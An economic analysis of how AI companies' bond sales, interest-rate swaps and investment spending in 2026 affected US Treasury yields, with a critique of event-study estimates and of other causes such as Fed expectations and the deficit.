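A new 30-year bond that sells at face value and yields 5.5% has a duration of about 14.61. A new ten-year Treasury yielding 4.75% has a duration of about 7.89. So $5 billion of the 30-year bond carries as much interest-rate risk as 5 × 14.61 ÷ 7.89, or about $9.3 billion, of ten-year Treasuries. If yields rose by one percentage point, holders of either amount would lose roughly $730 million. The same $5 billion in five-year notes yielding 5% would carry only as much risk as about $2.8 billion of ten-year Treasuries.

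Extremely long bonds add less interest-rate risk than their maturities suggest. At a yield of 5.5%, a 50-year bond has a duration of about 17 and a 100-year bond about 18. Payments that far in the future are worth so little today that postponing them further hardly changes the price.

In February 2026, De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, applied this conversion to AI debt in *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*. They started from Wall Street forecasts of about $300 billion in AI-related investment-grade bonds for the year and calculated that these could supply as much as $360 billion of ten-year equivalents, about an eighth of the amount from Treasury issuance. Their multiplier of 1.2 looks reasonable, since the rough mix of maturities estimated earlier for hyperscaler bonds gives about 1.1.

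By June, Srini Ramaswamy had a higher estimate of roughly 15% of the Treasury's supply, which he called "a huge number" in a Reuters article carried by BNN Bloomberg. Oracle, once a minor seller of long-term debt, had become one of the largest suppliers of duration among investment-grade companies. Later data support the higher estimate. EconoTimes counted about $368 billion of investment-grade AI bonds by late November, or about $440 billion of ten-year equivalents at the Dallas Fed's conversion rate. If $360 billion is an eighth of the Treasury's supply, $440 billion is about 15%.

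Both percentages seem to compare AI bonds with the Treasury's gross issuance, because they imply that the government supplies about $2.9 trillion of ten-year equivalents a year. Net borrowing could hardly produce that figure, since it is only about $2 trillion and much of the debt the government sells matures in less than ten years.

The AI companies' share of the net increase in duration is probably higher than 15%. Existing bonds lose duration as they age, and the government has far more bonds outstanding than the AI companies do. This aging offsets much of the duration that Treasury auctions add but very little of what AI bonds add. However, if higher yields lead other companies to sell fewer long bonds, the total supply grows by less than the AI bonds add.

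### Private loans and interest-rate swaps

AI borrowers can also add duration without selling a long bond, by using interest-rate swaps. In these contracts, one side pays a fixed interest rate and the other pays a floating rate, both on an agreed sum that neither side hands over.

Suppose a data-centre owner borrows $1 billion from a private credit fund at a floating rate, say the short-term market rate plus three percentage points. The rent the owner collects is fixed for many years, so a large rise in interest rates could wipe out the profit. To avoid this, the owner signs a swap with a dealer bank, agreeing to pay 4.5% and receive the short-term rate. The short-term rate received from the dealer cancels the one owed to the fund, so the owner pays 4.5% plus the three percentage points, or 7.5%, whatever happens to interest rates.

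The dealer now receives a fixed rate and pays a floating one, like someone who has borrowed short-term to buy a fixed-rate bond. It loses money if interest rates rise, and to avoid that risk it can sell Treasuries or find someone else who wants to receive a fixed rate. Either way, investors have to absorb the interest-rate risk of a long-term bond, even though nobody has issued one. De Vere and colleagues call this synthetic duration supply.

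Companies that could sell long bonds also have reasons to use swaps. Ramaswamy points out that many institutions limit how much debt they hold from any one company and how much duration they take on. When investors reach those limits, a technology company can sell shorter or floating-rate debt and use a swap to fix its interest cost for longer.

De Vere and colleagues report that these swaps may have supplied at least $50 billion of ten-year equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. At that pace they would add $200 billion a year, more than half as much as the $360 billion from bonds. That would be a considerable addition to the $540 billion of ten-year notes the Treasury sold in the year before June 2026. But the $50 billion figure is based on anecdotes from people in the market, so it is much less certain than the figures for bonds. Ramaswamy thought in June that the quarterly amount had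 probably risen.

If borrowers' use of swaps is raising Treasury yields, swap spreads should rise too. A swap spread is the fixed rate on a swap minus the Treasury yield of the same maturity. At long maturities it has been negative for years, so a "higher" spread often means a less negative one. When many borrowers want to pay a fixed rate, dealers demand a higher one. Traders can then receive that rate on a swap and sell Treasuries, which pushes up Treasury yields. Because this trade ties up capital, traders don't do enough of it to close the gap completely, so Treasury yields rise less than swap rates and the swap spread goes up.

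Extra government debt should have the opposite effect on the swap spread. The Treasury has to offer higher yields to sell its bonds, and swap rates rise by less, so the spread falls. Both corporate and government borrowing raise Treasury yields, but the direction of the swap spread can help identify which one is responsible.

### When AI companies take the place of banks

Investors have only so much room for corporate bonds, so hyperscalers might push other companies out of the market. This matters most if those companies are banks, because banks usually swap their bonds to a floating rate. De Vere and colleagues explain how a bank's bond then transfers interest-rate risk from the Treasury market to the buyer of the bond:

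1. A bank sells a $1 billion ten-year bond with a fixed rate to an insurer.
2. The bank prefers floating-rate debt, so it arranges a swap. A dealer pays it a fixed rate, and the bank pays the dealer a floating one.
3. The dealer now needs fixed payments from somebody else. It gets them from a hedge fund that has bought ten-year Treasuries with borrowed money. The fund pays the dealer a fixed rate and receives a floating one.
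4. The Treasury's fixed interest in effect passes through the hedge fund, the dealer and the bank to the insurer.

The insurer has lent money to a bank but bears the interest-rate risk of a Treasury, while the hedge fund owns the Treasury and bears little of that risk.

Now suppose Alphabet sells the $1 billion bond and the bank sells nothing. The insurer still gets its ten-year bond, and the total amount of corporate debt is the same. But Alphabet wants a fixed rate, so it doesn't need a swap. The dealer no longer needs fixed payments from the hedge fund, so the fund has to find another partner or sell its Treasuries. Either way, another investor must bear the interest-rate risk on those Treasuries, which the insurer used to take.

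Nobody has established that hyperscaler bonds are displacing other companies' bonds on a large scale, and De Vere and colleagues only call it "conceivable". Banks and other financial firms accounted for about 38% of investment-grade issuance in 2025, so there is plenty to displace. But BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* (2026) puts total investment-grade issuance for 2026 at more than $1.5 trillion, already a record. Hyperscaler bonds therefore seem to have mostly added to total issuance rather than displaced other companies' bonds, though banks might have borrowed more without the competition.

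The $360 billion already counts all the duration risk in the AI bonds, so displacement only changes how much of that risk other borrowers offset. If Alphabet displaces a power company that would have sold a fixed-rate bond of the same length and kept the fixed rate, total duration doesn't change. If it displaces a bank that would have swapped its bond to a floating rate, total duration rises by the full duration of Alphabet's bond.

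### Hedging around a bond sale

The companies and investors involved in a bond sale may also sell Treasuries to protect themselves from changes in interest rates. For example, a company that plans to sell $5 billion of 30-year bonds in two weeks would pay an extra $5 million a year if yields rose by 10 basis points before the sale. It can protect itself by borrowing and selling Treasuries, then buying them back when it sells its own bonds. If yields rise in the meantime, Treasuries get cheaper and the company makes a profit that offsets its higher interest bill. Selling the Treasuries pushes their yields up before the bond sale, and buying them back pushes yields down again.

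The banks that arrange and trade the bonds have a similar problem, because they may own some of them for days or weeks and want to earn the credit spread without betting on interest rates. BNY explains that banks and dealers often sell Treasuries when they take on corporate bonds, to keep their exposure to interest rates the same. They can buy the Treasuries back when they sell the corporate bonds to other investors.

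Some buyers do the same for much longer. Suppose a hedge fund thinks a 30-year Amazon bond is cheap compared with a Treasury but has no opinion about interest rates. It buys $100 million of the Amazon bond and sells a similar amount of 30-year Treasuries. If all yields rise by one percentage point, it loses about $14.6 million on the Amazon bond and gains about as much on the Treasuries it sold. It earns the spread as long as it keeps both positions.

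TwentyFour describes buyers' hedging as a second round of selling pressure on Treasuries, after insurers and pension funds choose corporate bonds over them. This is true for the market as a whole, but both effects can't apply in full to the same bond. If an insurer buys the Amazon bond and keeps its interest-rate risk, it has no reason to sell Treasuries as a hedge. If a hedge fund buys the bond and sells Treasuries, it passes the risk to whoever buys those Treasuries. In both cases, investors as a group have to absorb the interest-rate risk of one Amazon bond.

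Hedging mainly changes when the upward pressure on Treasury yields appears and at which maturities. An insurer may reduce its Treasury purchases gradually over several months, while a hedge fund sells Treasuries on the day of the deal, at the same maturity as the new corporate bond. The rise in yields around a deal can therefore include the temporary effect of hedging as well as the lasting effect of more long-term debt.

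Data on what investors own often can't show whether they are hedging. BNY finds that banks cut their holdings of long-term Treasuries by 12% in 2026 and increased their holdings of investment-grade corporate bonds by 9%. The banks may have been hedging or may have preferred the higher yields on corporate debt.

### Higher investment and inflation

The AI boom could raise Treasury yields by increasing the demand for investment, even if investors didn't require a higher term premium to hold more long-term debt. In June, Thomas Urano of the investment firm Sage Advisory put AI companies' capital spending at $750 billion to $850 billion a year and compared it to a federal stimulus package. This spending, about 2.5% of US GDP, uses workers, equipment and savings that could have gone into other projects. When companies want to invest more than people want to save at current interest rates, real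 interest rates tend to rise until companies drop some projects or people save more.

If a wave of investment pushed demand beyond what the economy could produce, the Fed would need higher real short-term rates to prevent overheating. The ten-year yield would rise as soon as investors expected this, perhaps long before the Fed acted.

This effect doesn't depend on bond sales. If Microsoft paid for a data centre entirely from its own cash, it would still hire the same builders and buy the same chips. It also couldn't use that cash to buy Treasury bills or to pay shareholders, who might have lent it to somebody else. Real yields could therefore stay high even if hyperscalers stopped selling bonds, as long as they kept building.

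Jonathan Hill, who leads US inflation market strategy at Barclays, saw signs of this in the spring. Real yields had risen while expected inflation had stayed fairly contained, which he considered consistent with an AI investment boom. An oversupply of long bonds could produce the same pattern, and Hill thought government borrowing was driving yields too. The pattern is evidence against an ordinary inflation scare, but it does less to show what else raised yields.

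According to a trading-desk note quoted by Pound Sterling Live, a currency news site, real rates have to rise far enough for investors to buy the debt of both the government and the AI companies. The desk expects other private borrowers to make most of the adjustment, since "Governments rarely volunteer austerity". In that case AI companies raise the government's borrowing costs, but it is households and smaller companies that cut their spending.

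AI spending can also raise inflation. Data centres need electricity, skilled construction workers and advanced chips. Supplies of these can't all grow quickly, so they may become more expensive for everyone who needs them. Investors then want a higher yield to make up for inflation, and they may expect the Fed to respond to it by raising short-term rates. If the Fed raises rates by more than inflation rises, real yields increase as well.

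The effect on long-term inflation is less clear. Hill thinks AI could make the economy more productive and ease inflation over time. Investors might then expect higher inflation for the next two years but lower inflation after that, so their ten-year forecast might barely change.

Hill points out that higher yields raise the government's interest costs, which it has to cover by selling more bonds, and this can push yields up again. On a national debt of $40 trillion, a 0.1 percentage point rise in yields would eventually cost up to $40 billion a year. The cost builds up slowly because the government pays the new rate only as it replaces old debt.

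### Telling the channels apart

The table shows the expected effects of each channel while it is operating. The first row, more government debt, is for comparison. The swap spread is the swap rate minus the Treasury yield.

| Channel | Term premium | Expected short-term rates | Real yield | Expected inflation | Swap spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More Treasury bonds | Up | Little change | Up | Little change | Down |
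| More long AI bonds | Up | Little change | Up | Little change | Up in the Dallas Fed's account; down if buyers sell Treasuries to make room |
| Private loans swapped to fixed rates | Up | Little change | Up | Little change | Up |
| AI bonds displacing bank bonds | Up | Little change | Up | Little change | Up |
| Hedging around a sale | Up, partly temporary | Little change | Up, partly temporary | Little change | Down if hedgers sell Treasuries; up if they use swaps |
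| Higher investment demand | Little change | Up | Up | Little change, perhaps lower later | Little change |
| Higher inflation and Fed rates | Little change, unless inflation becomes less predictable | Up | Up if the Fed raises rates by more than inflation | Up, mainly in the next few years | Little change |

AMRO's economists use similar predictions to interpret what happens when hyperscalers announce bond sales. According to Newsroom America, they treat a higher term premium as a sign of duration supply and a higher real yield as a possible sign of investment demand. For the inflation and policy channel, they look at expected short-term rates and breakeven inflation, the gap between the yields on ordinary and inflation-protected Treasuries.

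The real yield is the least useful of these signs, because almost every channel raises it. Expected short-term rates are better for separating duration supply from investment demand. If real yields rise while expected short-term rates stay the same, extra duration is the more likely explanation. If both rise while expected inflation doesn't, higher investment demand is more likely. But any error in estimating expected short-term rates creates an opposite error in the term premium.

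De Vere and colleagues look for signs of AI borrowing in swap spreads, which have the advantage of being directly observable. But their prediction that AI debt raises the swap spread is more convincing for swapped loans than for ordinary bonds. An insurer that sells Treasuries to buy an Oracle bond lowers the spread, as does a hedge fund that sells Treasuries to hedge one. With enough of this selling, AI debt could raise Treasury yields without raising swap spreads.

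## What happens to Treasury yields when a hyperscaler sells bonds?

On days when hyperscalers announce new bonds, the ten-year Treasury yield rises about 3.8 basis points more than it does on other days, on average. Leilei Lu and Fan (Dora) Xia, economists at AMRO, estimated this from deals by the five companies between January 2023 and October 2026. Theirs is one of the few direct measurements of AI borrowing's effect on government yields. But it measures a one-day change and is a poor guide to how much all the borrowing together has raised yields.

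Economists could instead compare yields with bond sales month by month, and they would find that both rose in 2026. But so did oil prices and expectations of Fed increases, and a monthly comparison can't separate these influences. Causation could also run the other way, since a company that expects yields to rise has a good reason to borrow early. An event study avoids some of these problems by looking only at a short period around a piece of news:

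**estimated effect = average change in yield on announcement days − average change on other days**

Oil prices and the Fed still move yields on announcement days, but their effects roughly cancel out over enough deals if they push yields up about as often as down. The method fails if something else regularly pushes yields in the same direction on the days companies choose for their announcements.

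Researchers focus on announcements because traders act on news. A dealer who hears that Amazon is selling $20 billion of bonds will offer less for Treasuries before investors pay for the new bonds several days later. Large, highly rated companies usually announce a deal in the morning and price it that afternoon, so one day's change in yields covers the announcement, the orders and the pricing.

### AMRO's 14 deals

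Lu and Xia's sample has 14 new bond issues. They left out Microsoft's two bond exchanges and two announcements that fell on the same days as major economic data, according to Newsroom America. Leaving out those announcements was sensible, because a surprising jobs report can move the ten-year yield by ten basis points within minutes.

A rise of 3.8 basis points is small but not trivial. It lowers the price of a ten-year Treasury note by about 0.3%, so an investor holding $100 million of these notes loses about $300,000. If the government sold $40 billion of ten-year notes at the higher yield, it would pay about $15 million more in interest each year.

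The real yield rose by about 3.1 basis points more on announcement days than on other days, and the term premium by about 2.5. Lu and Xia found no statistically significant change in expected inflation, as measured by breakeven rates, or in expected short-term interest rates. They conclude that deals raise yields mainly by adding duration and possibly by signalling how much investment the AI boom needs. They see little support for an explanation based on inflation and Fed policy.

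The results fit extra duration better than investment demand, which should mainly have raised expected short-term rates. But the evidence that those expectations didn't rise is weak. If the term premium accounts for 2.5 of the 3.8 basis points, expected short-term rates account for the other 1.3. That is a third of the total, although Lu and Xia can't distinguish it from zero with 14 deals.

The term premium is also an unreliable guide to the cause, because the models that estimate it often attribute a large part of any daily move in the ten-year yield to it, whatever caused the move. Real yields likewise account for most of the movement in Treasury yields on ordinary days. A useful check would be to look at other days when the ten-year yield rose by about four basis points. If the term premium usually accounted for two-thirds of those rises as well, the split on announcement days would be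 very weak evidence of an effect from bond supply.

Lu and Xia also looked at settlement days, when investors pay for the bonds, and found only small and statistically insignificant changes in yields. If funds were selling Treasuries at the last minute to raise the cash, yields should have risen then. The result suggests that traders had already reacted to the news. It doesn't show that the earlier rise lasted, because yields could have fallen back before settlement.

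### How reliable is the estimate?

In recent years, the standard deviation of daily changes in the ten-year yield has been about six basis points, so the average of 14 such days has a standard error of 6 ÷ √14, or about 1.6 basis points. This gives a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 6.9 basis points. The data suggest that yields rise on announcement days, but the average rise could be very small or almost twice the estimate.

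A single unusual day could also change the result. Suppose bad inflation news raised the yield by 20 basis points on one of the 14 days. The average for the other 13 would be about 2.6 basis points, which would no longer be statistically significant.

More deals would reduce this kind of error, but not the bias that arises because companies choose when to borrow. Their banks tell them to avoid Fed meetings and to launch when investors are keen to buy. Those are often days when share prices are rising and investors are moving out of Treasuries into riskier assets. Treasury yields would then tend to rise on announcement days even if the deals had no effect. The bias could also go the other way, if companies rush to borrow on days when yields are falling. TwentyFour Asset Management describes hyperscalers as insensitive to the price of borrowing, which may make them less particular about timing,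 but they still have no reason to launch a deal during a market panic.

Companies also tend to sell bonds soon after they publish quarterly results. For example, Meta launched a $30 billion bond sale on 30 October 2025. The day before, it had reported its results and raised its spending forecast, and Jerome Powell, then the Fed chair, had warned that a December rate cut was not certain. Investors still reacting to either piece of news could have moved Treasury yields on the day of the sale. Excluding days with major economic data doesn't remove this overlap.

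Hedging makes the daily figure harder to interpret. Some companies sell Treasuries before a deal and buy them back when they price it. This raises yields on days that the study counts as "other days" and lowers them on the announcement day, which makes the estimate too small. Banks and hedge funds that sell Treasuries to hedge their new corporate bonds make the estimate larger. The 3.8 basis points include the effects of all these trades, and part of the rise may disappear once the hedgers close their positions.

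### Did investors know the deals were coming?

Lu and Xia warn that their estimate may understate the full response because investors often anticipate large deals. According to BNY, when investors expect a company to borrow, the spreads on its existing bonds tend to widen in advance. From late June 2026, spreads on 30-year hyperscaler bonds and the 30-year Treasury yield both rose. Investors may have been preparing for a long series of deals, in which case a study of announcement days would miss most of the effect. But the two could have risen together for other reasons, so this is much weaker evidence than an event study provides.

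Baird-Remba (2026), in *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite*, reported in October that credit strategists also complained that AI companies gave investors too little warning of their borrowing, which they considered "poorly telegraphed". This is compatible with Lu and Xia's warning, because investors may be sure that Amazon will borrow heavily this year without knowing whether it will sell bonds on Tuesday, or whether it will seek $15 billion or $30 billion.

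The prices of new bonds suggest that investors found the deals harder to absorb as the summer went on. To attract buyers, a company usually has to offer a little more yield on a new bond than its existing bonds pay, a difference traders call a concession. By BNY's figures, the concession was 5 basis points for Nvidia in June but more than 20 for Amazon in July and Alphabet in August. On a 30-year bond, 20 basis points of extra yield is worth almost 3% of the price. A large deal therefore affects the company's own borrowing cost more than it affects Treasury yields, which move by 3.8 basis points.

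### Why the effects don't add up to 53 basis points

Adding up the effects of individual deals gives a misleading estimate of how much AI borrowing raised the ten-year Treasury yield in 2026, because it ignores what investors already expected. Multiplying 14 deals by 3.8 basis points gives 53 basis points, about two-fifths of the 135-basis-point rise between February and October 2026. The 14 deals also go back to January 2023, but the sum would be misleading even if all of them had taken place in 2026.

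Suppose each deal permanently raises the ten-year yield by 3.8 basis points. Investors know that there will be about 14 deals over the next 960 or so trading days but don't know when, so they add 53 basis points to the yield before the first one. The chance of a deal on any given day is about 1.5%. When a day passes without a deal, investors expect slightly fewer in total, and the yield falls by about 0.055 basis points. When a company announces a deal, the yield rises by about 3.745. An event study would report the difference between the two kinds of day, which is 3.8 basis points. But the 14 rises and 946 small falls cancel out, and the yield finishes where it started.

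More generally, in this example:

**change in yield over the period = effect of one deal × (actual deals − expected deals)**

If investors had expected ten deals and got 14, the yield would have risen by about 15 basis points. In the original example, AI borrowing keeps yields 53 basis points higher, but none of that increase happens during the period. An event study can therefore measure the effect of one deal correctly and still explain very little about why yields rose in a particular year.

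The sum also assumes that each effect is permanent, which may be wrong. Lu and Xia say that recent BIS research suggests a deal's effect on Treasury yields is short-lived. They appear to be referring to *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), a BIS bulletin of 27 October on how companies finance AI infrastructure with long-term debt and arrangements outside their balance sheets.

The effect of repeated deals depends heavily on how quickly each rise in yields fades. Suppose the 3.8 basis point rise halves every five trading days. If hyperscalers announced a deal every three weeks, yields would be only about 2 basis points higher on average. Just after a deal they would be a little over 4 basis points higher, however many deals had come before, because temporary effects don't accumulate unless deals come very close together.

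A small sample can make a lasting effect look temporary, though. Over 20 trading days, the standard deviation of changes in the ten-year yield is about 27 basis points, if daily changes are independent. With 14 deals, the standard error of the average change is about 7 basis points. Even if every deal permanently raised yields by 3.8 basis points, researchers using AMRO's sample probably couldn't detect the increase after a month. To show that the effect fades, they would need many more deals or a way to remove the other influences on yields.

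Even if a deal's effect on yields does fade, AI borrowing could still have a lasting effect. Investors probably learn more from most deals about the timing of borrowing than about the total. A fund manager who already expects Alphabet to borrow $60 billion this year learns from a $20 billion deal that a third of it is arriving today. The market may need a few days to absorb the bonds, but the manager has no reason to change the forecast for the year. Investors are more likely to learn about the total when a company raises its spending plans, and any lasting rise in yields could happen then.

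The total effect of hyperscaler borrowing also depends on what other companies sell. *ai financing needs do not override cyclical drivers of yield*, a late May 2026 analysis by the asset manager PIMCO, finds that, excluding hyperscalers, 30-year bonds made up their smallest share of investment-grade dollar issuance in several years. If other companies are selling fewer long bonds, the hyperscalers are partly filling a gap. Traders may see an extra $20 billion of bonds on the day of a deal, but the market may end the year with much less than $20 billion of extra duration.

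The average effect of past deals may not apply to the next one. MSCI expects the pressure on Treasury yields to weaken, partly because rising spreads could limit how much more the hyperscalers borrow. An average of deals since 2023 would be slow to reflect that change.

### A comparison with government borrowing

Treasury announcements are a useful check on the size of AMRO's estimate. The government gives investors much more warning than companies do. According to Somogyi's paper on Treasury auctions, the Treasury schedules its long-term auctions in quarterly announcements and gives the amounts about a week before each auction.

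Economists therefore have to isolate the part of each announcement that surprised investors. Bi, Phillot and Zubairy do this using the price of Treasury futures, which are contracts to buy or sell Treasuries at a later date. The price should hardly move if investors expected the announced amount, but it should fall if the Treasury plans to borrow more than they expected. The size of the fall measures the surprise.

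Measuring the change over only 30 minutes also removes a lot of noise. If volatility were even throughout an eight-hour trading day, a daily standard deviation of six basis points would imply about 1.5 for half an hour. With 14 announcements, the standard error would be about 0.4 basis points, compared with 1.6 for full days. Researchers could do the same for hyperscaler deals by recording the minute when each company's banks announced the sale. They would miss any hedging later in the day, but could be more confident that the deal had caused the change.

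Bi and colleagues estimated an immediate rise of 1.7 basis points for a surprise worth 1% of GDP. A typical hyperscaler deal is far smaller. The companies sold about $160 billion of dollar bonds in the first nine months of 2026 and perhaps $94 billion in 2025. If they did so in 14 deals, the average was about $18 billion, or 0.06% of GDP. If hyperscaler bonds affected yields as much as government debt does, a deal of that size would raise the ten-year yield by only 0.1 basis points.

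AMRO's estimate is nearly 40 times as large. Even if a dollar of hyperscaler debt carries twice as much interest-rate risk as a dollar of government debt, the estimate is still about 20 times too large. Without that adjustment, a single deal could raise the yield by 3.8 basis points only if it convinced investors that about $700 billion of unexpected debt was coming. A surprisingly large deal might make investors expect more borrowing, but hardly that much, and certainly not for 14 deals in a row.

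So a permanent increase in duration probably explains only a small part of the change in Treasury yields on announcement days. Chance and the companies' choice of timing could explain some of the rest. Another likely cause is that dealers and other traders can't absorb a lot of bonds at once without a discount, even when they expect the sale. *Anticipated and Repeated Shocks in Liquid Markets* (Lou, Yan and Zhang, 2013) found this in the Treasury market, where prices fell in the days before auctions and recovered soon afterwards, although investors knew the dates and amounts in advance.

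Somogyi's account of the auctions helps explain why. The primary dealers, the banks and brokers that trade directly with the Fed, buy 41% of the average long-term auction and resell some of it over the following days. They want a lower price to compensate for the risk of holding the bonds in the meantime. Somogyi measures yields over three days around an auction because one day would miss part of this process. The banks that handle a hyperscaler deal and the investors who hedge it may need similar compensation.

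A deal could affect yields more than its size suggests if it attracted the Treasury's most reliable buyers. Somogyi notes that some investors bid at auctions for yields below those already available in the market, which suggests they care more about getting the bonds than about the exact price. If an insurer that bids this way bought an Oracle bond instead, the Treasury would have to sell to a buyer who demanded a higher yield. But nobody has shown that hyperscaler deals draw away enough of these buyers to close a gap of 20 or 40 times.

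### How yields react to new AI models

Long-term yields can also react to AI news even when no hyperscaler is selling bonds. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term Treasury yields tended to fall around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stay lower for weeks, as did the yields on corporate bonds and inflation-protected Treasuries. The falls added up to 1.5 percentage points, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (December 2025), which extended their work.

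The fall in yields is surprising because real interest rates should rise if a new model makes investors expect faster growth. People who expect to be richer have less reason to save, and companies want to invest more. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the releases may have lowered investors' growth expectations. Alternatively, investors may have come to see extreme outcomes as less likely. People who think AI might kill everyone, or make everyone so rich that savings hardly matter, have little reason to save for old age. If they start to think an ordinary future is more likely, they save more and yields fall.

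The December study added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to a sample of mostly closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. It compared yields with their level 15 business days before each release. Yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones, and no single model or company seemed to explain the pattern. The fall after closed releases and the difference between the two kinds of release were among the most reliable results. In some tests, the rise after open releases was hard to distinguish from the existing trend in yields. The confidence intervals were also wide enough to include large effects.

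These results count against a simple link between AI progress and expected borrowing. The companies behind closed models, or their partners, pay for many of the largest data centres. If investors mainly saw a successful new model as a sign that those companies would borrow more, yields should have risen after closed releases, but they fell. Most of the data come from before the borrowing surge of late 2025, though, so investors might react differently now.

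The model releases also show that adding up event-study results can be misleading. Adding up the bond deals implies that AI raised yields by 53 basis points, but the same method implies that model releases lowered them by 150, so AI's net effect would be a fall of almost a full percentage point. The ten-year yield actually rose from about 3.9% to 4.6% over 2023 and 2024, so other influences would have had to raise it by more than two percentage points. That isn't impossible, but it is a good reason to doubt the total.

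The effect of an individual bond deal is hard to isolate because news about AI can arrive at the same time. If four developers each release a major model every three months, there is a release about every 16 trading days. A window that starts 15 days before each release would then include nearly every day of the year, and almost every bond sale. A one-day window has less overlap, but investors may still learn something about AI from the deal itself. A company that borrows $25 billion for data centres shows confidence in future demand, and that could raise real yields even if the bonds put no strain on the market.

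Deals that separate investment from dollar borrowing would help distinguish these effects. By early June, Alphabet had announced an $80 billion stock sale, according to BNN Bloomberg. Real yields should have risen if investors took the sale as news that Alphabet would build more, while the term premium should have fallen if they mainly thought it would need to sell fewer bonds. Alphabet's sterling and yen bonds offer a similar test, because they can pay for the same data centres without adding long-term dollar debt. Large bond sales to fund takeovers, such as Paramount Skydance's, add dollar debt without any news about AI. If Treasury yields rise as much on those days as when hyperscalers sell bonds, the most likely cause is the size of the deals or the hedging around them.

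## How much of the 2026 rise in yields comes from AI borrowing?

The ten-year Treasury yield rose by about 90 basis points between late December 2025 and early December 2026. The supply of AI debt probably accounts for 10 to 15 of those basis points, though reasonable assumptions give estimates from 3 to about 30. A change in what investors expected from the Fed probably raised yields much more.

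### How yields moved

In the week before Christmas 2025, the ten-year yield was between 4.14% and 4.21% and the 30-year between 4.82% and 4.87%, according to a market summary from JWU (2025). The ten-year yield had fallen to 4.03% by 23 February (YCharts, *10 Year Treasury Rate*, 2026) and reached its low on 27 February, the last trading day before the war between the United States and Iran.

Yields rose for most of the next seven months. In May the 30-year yield reached its highest level since 2007. It then fell back, but passed that level again in August, at about 5.3%. It went above 5.61% on 29 September, and both yields peaked for the year on 5 October.

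Treasury yields fell for most of October and November, then rose again. By 1 December the ten-year yield was back above 5% after stronger jobs data and a rebound in share prices, as Liezel Once (2026) reported in *10-year Treasury yield pushes back above 5%*. Three days later the government announced that the economy had lost 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain, and yields slipped a little.

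| Date | Ten-year | 30-year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week of 22 December 2025 | 4.14%–4.21% | 4.82%–4.87% | JWU |
| 30 September 2026 | 5.29% | 5.64% | EconoTimes |
| 30 October | 4.94% | 5.31% | EconoTimes |
| 25 November | 4.85% | 5.23% | Morningstar |
| 3 December | 5.07% | 5.42% | Yicai |
| 4 December | 5.04% | 5.39% | RYT9 |

The autumn figures come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Yields Fell as the Fed Held Rates Steady in October* (2026), and the December ones from Yicai and the Thai news site RYT9. The figures mix official daily yields with market quotes, so differences of a basis point or two are not meaningful.

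From late December 2025 to 3 December 2026, the ten-year yield rose by about 90 basis points and the 30-year yield by about 57, so the gap between them halved from about 67 basis points to 34. This again counts against very long AI bonds as the main cause.

### Oil, the Fed and the deficit

On the worst days, news reports most often attributed the rise in yields to oil. *US 30-year yields hit highest level since 2007* (Banerjee, 2026) linked the 30-year yield's August high to stalled peace talks with Iran, which had sent oil above $90 a barrel and raised fears of inflation. Those fears had some basis, since consumer prices rose 3.6% over the year to September on the Fed's preferred measure.

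But oil prices alone can't explain the timing. Oil was already near $88 on 6 March, when the ten-year yield was only a little above 4.2%, according to Trading Economics' *US 10 Year Note Bond Yield traded above 4.2 percent* (2026).

Investors also did not come to expect much more inflation over the long run. On 3 December the ordinary ten-year Treasury yielded 5.07% and the inflation-protected one 2.93%, which implies that investors expected inflation of roughly 2.1% a year. If higher expected inflation had caused the whole 90 basis point rise in yields, investors in December 2025 would have expected inflation of only 1.2% a year. That is hard to believe, because inflation had been above 2% for more than four years. Most of the rise must have been in real yields, and oil probably affected those mainly by changing what investors expected the Fed to do.

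Those expectations shifted from rate cuts to rate increases during the year. In early March, after the economy lost 92,000 jobs in a month, traders thought the Fed would start cutting rates in July and might cut again by December. Instead, the Fed raised its rate by a quarter point on 16 September, to a range of 3.75% to 4%. At the end of that month, The Straits Times reported that traders expected at least one more increase by the end of the year and almost three more by the middle of 2027.

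Between March and September, the short-term rate that investors expected for mid-2027 rose by roughly 1.5 percentage points. If investors expected that increase to last five years, it would add 75 basis points to the ten-year yield and 25 to the 30-year. That is most of the actual rise in the ten-year yield and a little under half of the rise in the 30-year. Five years is a guess, and at seven years the effect would exceed the ten-year yield's entire rise. Still, a multi-year increase in expected short-term rates fits both the size of the rise in yields and the narrower gap between the two.

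Many bond investors would name the federal deficit as the main cause of the rise in yields. Ma reported that the deficit was on course for $2 trillion in the 2026 fiscal year, and that interest on the debt alone cost about $1 trillion. Investors now hold $31 trillion of US government debt, up from $4.5 trillion in 2007, according to Semafor's *US bond yields face pressure* (2026). A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations discussion *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* attributed higher yields to the deficit, strong growth, persistent inflation and expected Fed rate increases.

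Deficits explain the high level of yields better than the rise in 2026. The deficit was already about $1.8 trillion the year before, and investors knew that in February, when they accepted a yield of about 4%. Deficits could have caused much of the rise only if investors became less willing to finance them.

There are some signs that demand for Treasuries has weakened. TwentyFour Asset Management points out that Japanese investors, who used to buy long Treasuries at almost any price, can now earn attractive yields at home. In September, Yardeni Research thought that investors who had borrowed cheaply in yen to buy higher-yielding assets were closing those trades. Either change would make the same deficit more expensive to fund.

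### What the Treasury's buybacks were meant to do

In August the Treasury, under Secretary Scott Bessent, responded within a day to the 30-year yield's new high by expanding its programme of buying back long-term bonds. In a buyback, the government pays investors for a bond years before it is due and cancels it. It usually raises the money by selling new debt.

Buybacks ordinarily support market liquidity. A 30-year bond trades heavily for a few months after its auction and then much less, so a dealer who buys an old one from a client may struggle to resell it. If the government regularly bids for older bonds, dealers can hold them with less risk and offer clients better prices.

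The timing in August suggested a second aim of holding down long-term yields. That works if the Treasury raises the money by selling short-term bills, but hardly at all if it sells new 30-year bonds.

To offset AI borrowing through late November, the Treasury would have had to buy back about $240 billion of 30-year bonds with money raised from bills. AI companies' bonds had added about $440 billion of ten-year equivalents by then, and each $10 billion of such buybacks removes about $18.5 billion. A smaller programme would mostly work as a signal that the government is willing to rely less on long-term debt. Relying more on bills would make the government's interest costs rise faster when the Fed raises rates, because bills need constant refinancing.

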